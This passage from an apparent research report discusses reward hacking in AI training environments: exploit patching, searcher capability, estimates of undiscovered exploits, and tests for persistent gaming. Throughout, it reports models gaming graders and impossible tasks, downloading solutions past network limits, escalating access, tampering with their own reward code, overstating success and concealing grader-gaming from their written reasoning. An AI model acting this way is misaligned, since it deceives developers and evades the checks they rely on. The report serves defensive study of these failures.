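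Some of these fixes repaired tasks that nobody could pass, graders that marked right answers wrong, or crashes, rather than closing an exploit. The most common exploitable fault, found in 60 repositories, was feedback that gave away part of the answer or the hidden tests. In 16 repositories, which may overlap with those 60, a constant answer earned much of the score. The team found such cases by looking for large groups of rollouts with exactly the same score. In one environment, 53 of 225 rollouts ended with the same score as a program that always reported an error. That score was 75% of the best honest result.

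The team made 305 fixes, but it discovered many types of fault in rollouts, after its code review had missed them. By then the model had already had a chance to earn reward from those faults, and patching them did not undo what it had learned. Closing one exploit also often moved the gaming elsewhere. After the team removed later versions of the code from one set of software tasks, the model downloaded the solution from the internet in 24 of 66 audited rollouts. Those rollouts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

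Anthropic's month-long freeze in April 2026 happened partly because the company was producing environments faster than its automated reviews and the people who judged the results could handle. During the freeze, it rebuilt the system that ran the environments and flagged over 10% of those in use for reward gaming, broken tasks or misconfiguration. Each one had to pass a new review before returning to training.

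Finding a fault did not always lead to a patch. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It doesn't say how often this happened or whether it was before the freeze. It has since tightened its rules for dismissing warnings.

The longest test of repeated patching used simulated laws and regulations. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simplified rule systems for areas such as airline tickets, credit cards and drug patents. One model proposed plans to get the best outcome under the rules, and a second model simulated and scored the results. After each round of training, the researchers turned every successful loophole into a new written rule, and any plan that broke one of these rules received no reward.

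They ran five of these environments for 100 rounds. The best scores usually came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. Many later plans reused an old loophole but were worded to comply with the new rules.

Legislators have gone through a similar cycle. In 32 of the environments, the researchers started from real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Nobody asked the model to look for loopholes, but the ones it found matched 61% of those amendments. Under US rules on generic drugs, it first found a tactic for delaying competitors, one that Congress had restricted in 2003, and then another that the Supreme Court had opened to challenge in 2013. It later found others that Congress had still not closed by 2026.

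### Mechanism or wording

How long a patch lasts depends largely on whether it changes what earns reward or only forbids one way of earning it. Suppose the packing developer adds an instruction not to quit on the first line. A model can follow that instruction, write a program that quits on the second line, and still get the full reward. If the grader instead requires twenty passed tests, quitting earns no reward wherever it happens in the program.

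Liu and colleagues patched the simulated regulations by adding rules to the prompt, but never changed how the simulator scored outcomes. They say that many of the rules addressed the wording of a loophole but not its mechanism. The reward also included a bonus for beating the best score so far, which pushed the model to keep searching. The study is therefore good evidence that a growing list of prohibitions doesn't stop gaming, but weaker evidence about training environments, where a developer can rebuild the grader.

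Zarov and colleagues saw the same difference in a task to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. To catch agents that stored known answers, the grader changed the names and spacing in its test programs. One agent built a table of answers that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs, and the agent scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. When the team also altered the structure of the programs, the table failed on 98.6% of them. They write that the complete fix is to generate new test programs each time, which leaves no known answers to store.

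Their general advice is to "close the property, not the symptom". Moving the grader out of the model's reach does this, which probably explains why it achieved more in Zeng and colleagues' tests than the fifteen rounds that followed. But moving the grader doesn't help if it checks the wrong thing. A grader that checks only whether the parcels fit, and ignores the number of vans, has the same fault on a separate machine.

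### How capable the searcher is

When a search finds no exploit, a better searcher may still find one. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, ran the same search with two models on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bugs from real software projects. A task counted as exploitable if its tests accepted a fix that behaved differently from the project's own. The search found 22.4% of the tasks exploitable with Claude Sonnet 4, and an average of 57.8% over three runs with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5.

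Some of these differences may be harmless, since two good repairs can behave differently in cases that nobody specified. A difference is more serious when the bug report mentions the case, as happened with Sonnet 5.5's repairs on 21.8% of the tasks. Rajan also searched R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks, where Sonnet 4 found exploits in two to four of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result.

Wrong repairs like these do end up in training data. Rajan examined 873 rollouts that had passed their tests, taken from a public collection that researchers had used to train an open coding agent. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of them wrong. A second model, which did not see the first one's verdicts, agreed on most of those and judged some others wrong too.

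Xiaomi's clean result has the same limitation. Zarov and colleagues found the solution still present in the environment for 519 of 2,698 coding tasks that Xiaomi had openly released. These may not be the tasks that Xiaomi's agent had cleared, and Xiaomi had cut off network access and limited the project history in its own training. But the finding is a reason for developers to repeat the search on environments that someone else has declared clean.

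A developer can partly make up for a weaker searcher by letting it read the grader's code. When Zeng and colleagues removed that access during hardening, Opus 5's later attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time instead of 12.1%. The developer also needs to replace the searcher as training goes on, because a model that improves for weeks may surpass the one that searched the environments at the start. By the end, the best available searcher may be the model in training.

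### The supply of new environments

Searching can be cheap. Testing the 49 SWE-bench tasks, including three runs of the stronger searcher, cost Rajan $14.36 in model fees, or about 30 cents a task. Checking the two public collections of training rollouts cost another $45.88 and $26.75. At 30 cents each, searching 100,000 tasks would cost about $30,000, compared with the $2.6 million Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models. Long tasks cost more. Thaman paid $5 to $50 per attempt with the leading models, so three attempts at each of 100,000 such tasks would cost at least $1.5 million.

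Repair is slower because each patch needs its own check. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the new tests that a language model wrote to block exploits also rejected the correct solution. A second model that judged the repairs declared seven exploitable tasks fixed when only one was. Running every new test on both the correct solution and the wrong one solved much of this problem. With this check, an automated method produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong repairs in one of the training collections.

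Manual patching is limited by how much time engineers can spend on it. Rajan reports that the maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro V2, took 404 engineer-hours to repair or remove 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes each. A single round of attacks afterward still found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

Suppose a developer adds 1,000 tasks a week, 22% of them need repair, and each repair takes 50 minutes. The repairs take about 185 hours a week, or roughly six engineers working 30 hours each. With only three engineers, the backlog grows by more than 100 tasks a week. A stronger searcher that finds faults in 58% of the tasks would raise the number of engineers needed to 16. Better searching therefore lengthens the known backlog at first, because it reveals faults that already existed.

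The developer can hire people, automate more of the repairs, or add fewer tasks. Anthropic temporarily did the last of these with its freeze. Patching shared components also helps. Avalon's 147 environments contained 2.2 million tasks, and 305 fixes could make a difference only because so many tasks shared the same grader or tools.

### Estimating how many exploits remain

Two independent searches can give a rough idea of what both have missed. Suppose one search of a set of environments finds 20 exploits and a second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second search found 10 of the 20 that we know about from the first, or half. If it found half of all the exploits, its 15 must be half of 30. In general, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ exploits found and *m* in common, the estimated total is

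N = n₁n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The two searches found 25 different exploits (20 + 15 − 10) out of an estimated 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10), so about 5 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. With numbers this small, chance can change the estimate a lot. An overlap of 8 would give a total of 37 or 38, and an overlap of 12 would give 25.

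Even with larger numbers, the estimate is probably too low. The formula assumes that finding an exploit in one search doesn't make it any likelier to turn up in the other. In reality some exploits are easy and both searches find them, while others are so obscure that both miss them. Suppose there are 15 easy exploits, each with an 80% chance of turning up in a search, and 45 hard ones with a 10% chance:

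| | Exploits | Found by each search, on average | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 15 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| Hard | 45 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| Total | 60 | 16.5 | 10.05 |

The formula gives 16.5 × 16.5 / 10.05, or about 27 exploits in total. The two searches together find about 23, so the developer would expect 4 more, but 37 remain.

More precisely, let *p* and *q* be an exploit's chances of turning up in the first and second search, with averages p̄ and q̄ over all exploits. For a large number of exploits, the formula gives roughly

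true total / (1 + Cov(p, q) / (p̄q̄))

If exploits that are easy for one searcher tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. Two copies of the same model are an extreme case. Zhong and colleagues expect even different models of the same generation to find similar exploits, because they have similar training and abilities. They consider this an advantage when the model in training is also from that generation, since it should miss the same exploits as the searcher. The similarity is less reassuring if the model in training is about to become more capable.

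Rajan's three runs with Sonnet 5.5 allow a small check of the formula, using exploitable tasks instead of single exploits. The runs found 28, 29 and 28 such tasks, and 35 different tasks in all. Of these, 29 turned up in at least two runs, so 21 turned up in all three. An average pair of runs therefore found 33 tasks between them, with about 24 in common, and the formula would have predicted one task still to be found. The third run found two more on average. The error is small, but all three runs used the same model and prompt, and the change from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5.5 added at least 17 tasks.

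The estimate improves if the two searchers differ as much as possible, for instance if they are a person and a model, or models from different companies, and only one can read the grader's code. The estimate tends to be too low, so a developer can use it to decide that an environment needs more work, but not that the environment is safe to train on.

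## Testing for gaming that survives the fix

A model can keep gaming its tasks after the developer has patched every known exploit and rerun training. This has four likely explanations. The environments may contain an exploit that nobody found. The model may have kept a habit from before the rollback point. It may have learned a general tendency to game from many tasks rather than from any single one. Or the gaming may have changed into a form that the monitor misses, so the developer may believe it has stopped.

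The developer has to patch an overlooked exploit, but for a carried-over habit has to rerun training from an earlier checkpoint or continue the repair for longer. Neither remedy does much about a general tendency to game, which the developer has to address across the whole mix of training tasks. If the monitor misses the gaming, the developer has to improve detection before choosing any remedy.

### Telling the explanations apart

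The developer can separate the explanations by giving the retrained model test tasks that never enter its training. If one explanation accounted for all the gaming, the results should look roughly like this:

| Explanation | Old exploit reopened | Exploit types kept out of training | Tasks with no honest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit nobody found | Rarely uses it | Rarely uses them | Usually admits failure |
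| A habit from before the rollback | Often uses it | Rarely uses them | Tries the old exploit |
| A general tendency | Often uses it | Often uses them | Tries whatever might pass |
| Gaming the monitor misses | Few flags, but many answers fail hidden tests | Few flags, but many answers fail hidden tests | Passes without a flag |

The explanations overlap in practice, because a model that uses an overlooked exploit for long enough will also form a habit. Another test is to change what the model believes its grader rewards. If the gaming rises and falls with that belief, it comes from reward-seeking.

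A carried-over habit is the easiest to check for, since the developer still has the checkpoint where the rerun started. In the parcel-packing task, the model quit early in 1% of rollouts before any reinforcement learning, in 2% at step 50, and in 1.3% at step 110 after retraining from step 50. The rerun therefore did not teach the model to quit early more often, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint would gain little. If the retrained model had quit early in 5% of rollouts, something in the patched environments would still be rewarding early exits.

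The developer can look for overlooked exploits by scoring the same rollouts with the training grader and a stricter one. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes a test set the group built for this. It has about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, with a faulty grader for each type and one secure grader. A rollout that passes the faulty grader and fails the secure one is suspect, even if nobody recognises the trick. Someone still has to read these rollouts, because many of the apparent exploits in one of EleutherAI's training runs were genuine attempts with bugs that the faulty grader's tests missed.

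Retraining a model to stop gaming some tasks can leave related behaviour in place, as an early experiment showed. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. A final task, which the model never trained on, let it edit the code that computed its own reward, and it did this in 45 of 32,768 trials. The researchers then trained the same model to stop gaming the earlier tasks. It tampered with its reward less often afterwards, but did not stop. A developer who tested only the earlier tasks would have missed the remaining tampering.

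### Exploits the model has never seen

EleutherAI also measured how far gaming spreads to unfamiliar exploits. The researchers fine-tuned four models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types, then tested them on the other 13. For two of the models, the share of exploits they used successfully was:

| Model after fine-tuning | Asked to look for exploits | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | About 35% | About 25% |
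| Qwen 3 32B | About 35% | Below 5% |

The two models were equally good at finding new exploits when asked, so the difference in the last column reflects their propensity to game rather than their ability. Testing only with the request would have made them look equally bad, while testing only without it would have understated what Qwen can do if a user or a task pushes it towards gaming. The larger GPT-OSS 120B also gamed unfamiliar exploits significantly more after fine-tuning, with or without the request. The smallest model, Qwen 3 4B, failed to find many of the exploits, and its honest code was often so poor that its mistakes could not be distinguished from gaming.

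Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. Exceptions included an exploit that involves replacing mock functionality. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed some ability to find this exploit only after training.

Whether a model learns to game seems to depend at least as much on the training tasks and method as on the model family, so we can't assume that Qwen models are safe from gaming that spreads. EleutherAI found that the 8B and 14B Qwen models learned to game very slowly in reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked for it. In one run, the gap between the faulty and secure graders' scores grew a fifth as fast as the reward. But Wong and colleagues' Qwen3-4B found its loophole within about 100 steps, and neither GPT-OSS model in the UK team's document setting learned to game.

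The exploits in such a test have to work differently from those in training. For the packing task, programs that alter the parcel list or read stored answers would make a better test than another version of the early exit.

### Tasks that cannot be solved honestly

An impossible task makes gaming easy to count, since any pass must come from an exploit. It also gives the model the most to gain from one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two sets of such tasks. One consists of coding problems. In the other, the model operates a computer through its screen and receives requests such as forwarding an email that does not exist. The model should go back to the user rather than write a new email and forward that.

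*Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card, reports that Mythos Preview gamed the coding problems 37.5% of the time with no special prompt and 20.0% of the time with a prompt that discouraged gaming. The rates for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. Mythos Preview therefore gamed less than its predecessor, mainly because it responded better to the instruction, but the instruction did not eliminate the gaming.

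The same model looks very different in other settings:

| Behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview | Rate |
|---|---|
| Got round network restrictions in training to download a shortcut | About 0.01% of episodes |
| Tried to do so | About 0.05% |
| Escalated its access in training when blocked | About 0.2% |
| Gamed an impossible computer-use task, with a prompt against it | 3.8% |
| Gamed an impossible computer-use task, with a neutral prompt | 13.3% |
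| Gamed an impossible coding task, with a prompt against it | 20.0% |
| Gamed an impossible coding task, with no special prompt | 37.5% |

The training rates come from an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts. Each rate covers one kind of behaviour, so it leaves out other gaming. Most of the training tasks could be solved honestly, so a rate measured on impossible tasks predicts everyday use poorly. It is still useful for comparing two checkpoints, because gaming on impossible tasks is common enough to measure with a few hundred rollouts.

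Other evaluations of released models in 2026 show the same spread. Rogero reports that Opus 4.6 tried to game the task in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks that METR used. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 rollouts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and the reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. The research organisation Transluce found severe cases of overstating success or weakening oversight in nearly 2% of transcripts of real coding sessions. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on the same set-up.

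Newer models have since replaced all of these, and we can't infer from their greater capability whether they game more or less. Rogero cites two benchmarks on which more capable models generally gamed more, with exceptions for GPT models on one and Claude models on the other. On a third benchmark, more capable models gamed less.

### How honest answers can teach gaming

A developer might expect to avoid a general tendency by training only on honest work. An experiment by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found a case where this made gaming more common. It went in three steps:

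1. GPT-4o-mini solved coding problems under a prompt that encouraged gaming. Some of the problems included a wrong test, which a model could pass only by writing special code for it.
2. The researchers removed every solution that gamed the tests, using a language model as a judge and then checking many of the answers by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They trained on those examples without the prompt that had encouraged gaming.

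Every final answer in the training data was honest, yet the model gamed more often after training than before, even on the same kinds of problems it was trained on. The researchers attribute this to the reasoning that came before the answers. After reading a prompt that encourages gaming, a model may reason about how to satisfy the tests, decide against writing special code for them, and answer honestly. Training on that rollout makes the model more likely to repeat the reasoning about tests as well as the honest answer.

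Readers of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* questioned how much of the reasoning was suspicious. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers sampled ten examples and found that seven looked innocent, two were as suspicious as those in the post and one was in between. Over the whole set, 50% of the reasoning mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests and 20% noticed that a test was wrong. These figures make the explanation plausible but don't rule out a subtler influence from the examples.

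One commenter suggested that the reasoning might influence the model more than the honest answers do because the model already wrote honest answers most of the time, which left training little to change in them. The reasoning was less familiar, so training would have changed it more, and later answers would then have followed the new reasoning.

The researchers also tried the same examples on other OpenAI models, including some that already gamed a lot. Gaming rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. All of them still gamed more than they did after ordinary training on honest answers. Honest examples can therefore reduce gaming in a model that games often, but still work less well than they should because of where they came from.

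This matters for the rollouts that a developer saves from a discarded model. If the packing developer rescores the rollouts from step 110 and keeps only real solutions, those solutions still come from a model that quits early half the time, and their reasoning may focus on how the grader ends a run. Honest rollouts from step 50 or earlier would be safer. To see whether the difference matters, the developer can train one small model on each set and test both with the old exploit still available.

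### Why varied training may favour a general tendency

Fixing environments one at a time works best when the model learns a separate, narrow habit from each exploit. Recent theory suggests that large and varied training runs may instead favour strategies that work in many environments.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks down changes in how common a trait is during reinforcement learning into the measurable training pressures that cause them. The team tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, with the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that succeed across environments, such as seeking reward.

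The simple learning rule from the packing example shows how this could happen. Suppose each environment has its own exploit, which starts in 1% of rollouts there. A general strategy of working out what the grader accepts starts in only 0.1% of rollouts but works everywhere. Applying the rule to each strategy separately, and counting only the steps on which it can earn reward, the narrow exploit needs about 110 steps to reach half of rollouts and the general strategy about 1,010. With a fixed budget of 1,200 steps, the results depend on how many environments share it:

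| Environments | Steps in each | Total steps until narrow exploits reach half | Total steps until the general strategy does | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 110 | 1,010 | Narrow exploit |
| 5 | 240 | 540 | 1,010 | Narrow exploits |
| 20 | 60 | 2,160, after the run has ended | 1,010 | General strategy |

With these numbers, the general strategy emerges first once there are about ten environments. If it were ten times rarer at the start, it would need roughly ten times as many environments. That relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a more detailed toy model, also found a nearly straight boundary between the two outcomes. Such models leave out nearly everything about how a language model generalises, so they give a reason to run the experiment but can't replace it.

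If the prediction is right, closing one exploit out of twenty delays the general strategy only from about step 1,010 to step 1,070. Closing most of them could delay it beyond the end of the run, so patches made before training are more useful together than you would expect from the effect of any one.

Patching the grader afterwards and training further reduces a habit of quitting early, but it doesn't weaken a reward-seeker's motive, because a reward-seeker that does the task under the patched grader earns as much as a model that wanted to do it. Measured gaming would fall to zero in every patched environment and return in the next faulty one, so the test needs exploit types that the developer has never patched.

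### Testing beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues' grader gap measures whether a model follows what it believes its grader prefers, so it can detect a tendency to game graders even when every grader is sound. The developer would measure the gap in the checkpoint from before the rerun and again in the retrained model. If the patches worked but the gap stayed the same, the model would no longer have the opportunities to game that the patches removed, but it would still be inclined to follow what it believes its grader prefers.

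The growing gap that Højmark and colleagues found in o3 may not be typical. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3's public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards (RLVR) and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it, as the theory about varied training would suggest, but no experiment has yet changed only the variety of the tasks and measured the gap. vigji released the code, the trained models and all the test results, so anyone can check the replication.

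Capable models also make the results harder to interpret. OpenAI observed that by the end of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning about tests and rewards could become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in an alignment evaluation. A model may also recognise an evaluation but guess wrongly what it rewards, for instance following a dangerous instruction because it thinks the test is about obedience. A change in behaviour might then come from a new guess about the test rather than a change in the underlying tendency.

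### Alignment training as a broader remedy

If bad tendencies can spread across tasks, good ones may too. OpenAI tested this by mixing a small amount of training on beneficial traits into a broader post-training run. The added conversations covered fields such as health, education, science and law, and put pressure on traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The researchers evaluated the model on more than 50 benchmarks of alignment and beneficial behaviour. It did better on over 80% of them than a model trained with the same compute but without the added conversations.

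This is good evidence that training can improve behaviour well beyond the situations it covers, since the matched model is a control. It also fits Anthropic's experiment with alignment environments, which reduced biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5 although nobody had found a single cause. A developer facing a general tendency can use such training without a list of exploits.

Alignment training may improve behaviour only in some settings. Rogero describes earlier work in which Anthropic used human feedback to train a model that had learned to game its rewards. Misaligned behaviour disappeared from casual chats but remained in more complex tasks. A developer who relies on alignment training should therefore test the model on long coding tasks with an open exploit, because a rise in general benchmark scores may be weak evidence of how it behaves on them.

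Both mechanisms could operate in the same run. Honest work is also a strategy that succeeds in every environment if the graders are sound and the model can do the tasks. More varied training would then strengthen honesty if the environments are well built and reward-seeking if they are faulty. On this view, patching and alignment training support each other, since each patch removes some of the reward for gaming that alignment training has to counteract.

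### When the gaming is harder to see

Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning, which reduced the model's mentions of gaming more than the gaming itself. Mentions and gaming can also diverge without such an accident. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and found a small number of training episodes in which Mythos Preview reasoned about how a grader would score its work without mentioning this in its written reasoning. In one episode, it considered how to disguise certain actions so that the grader would not notice them.

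Internal activity has its own difficulty, because the model's way of representing gaming can change during a rerun. Soubki and colleagues extend their formula for the spread of a trait to allow for this:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs)

The first term, selection, is the one given earlier, and it covers rollouts with more of the trait becoming more or less probable. The second, transmission, covers Δs, which is how much the same rollout's score changes with the update. Δs is zero for a trait that can be read directly from the text, such as whether a program quits early, but it may not be zero for a probe's score, since the same text can produce different activity in the updated model.

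Suppose a probe's average score on the packing model's rollouts falls from 0.30 before a rerun to 0.20 after it. The developer then feeds the new rollouts to the old checkpoint, and the probe's average is 0.28. This means 0.02 of the fall came from a change in what the model wrote and 0.08 from a change in how it represents the same text, so the probe needs retraining before anyone relies on it.

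Soubki and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by measuring activity in a layer that training could not alter. Developers usually can't freeze layers in a production run, but they can run saved rollouts through two checkpoints with little compute.

Gaming can also stay hidden when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Using its own tools, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Even after a good result, it is therefore worth comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. Hidden tests of whether the work is correct are the best check where they exist, because they don't depend on what the model writes about its intentions or on what a probe detects.

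### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the retrained model games in none of 1,000 test rollouts. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1,000. The highest rate that the test leaves plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/1,000 = 0.3%

Over ten million uses, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 cases of gaming. The same calculation for other test sizes gives:

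| Test rollouts with no gaming | Highest plausible rate | Cases in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. But behaviours do occur at rates within these limits. Denison and colleagues' model tampered with its reward in 0.14% of trials, and a test of 1,000 rollouts would have missed this about a quarter of the time. Mythos Preview's successful downloads in training occurred at a rate of 0.01%, and a test needs about 30,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that rare.

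A small remaining rate of gaming matters more if training continues, because the gaming can spread. The test-overwriting exploit that Wong and colleagues reported spread from a rate of 0.09%. Finding no gaming in 1,000 rollouts can't rule out a rate three times that high, so the developer should repeat the test during later training even if the first test finds none.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor catches every case. If it catches only a share *c* of cases, the limit rises to about 3/(1,000c), which is 0.6% for a monitor that catches half. The developer can estimate *c* by running the same test on the checkpoint from before the fix, where gaming is common, and reading a sample of rollouts by hand. This also confirms that the test can detect gaming. The estimate of *c* will be too high if the rerun has made the gaming subtler.

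Repeated attempts at the same few tasks provide less evidence than the same number of attempts spread across different tasks. Suppose the model always games on 2% of tasks and never on the rest. A test with 50 rollouts on each of 20 tasks has a 67% chance of including none of the affected tasks. A test with one rollout on each of 1,000 different tasks uses the same number of rollouts and would almost certainly find the problem.

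Even a large test provides little evidence about uses it doesn't resemble. Before Anthropic let staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview, it ran a 24-hour alignment review with about a dozen kinds of test. The review missed the most concerning behaviour, which the company discovered only by monitoring the model's internal use. Anthropic gives several reasons, including that the worst behaviour was rare and that its automated tester struggled to imitate very long tasks. More rollouts would have helped catch rare behaviour, but finding out how the model behaved in very long tasks required longer and more realistic tests.
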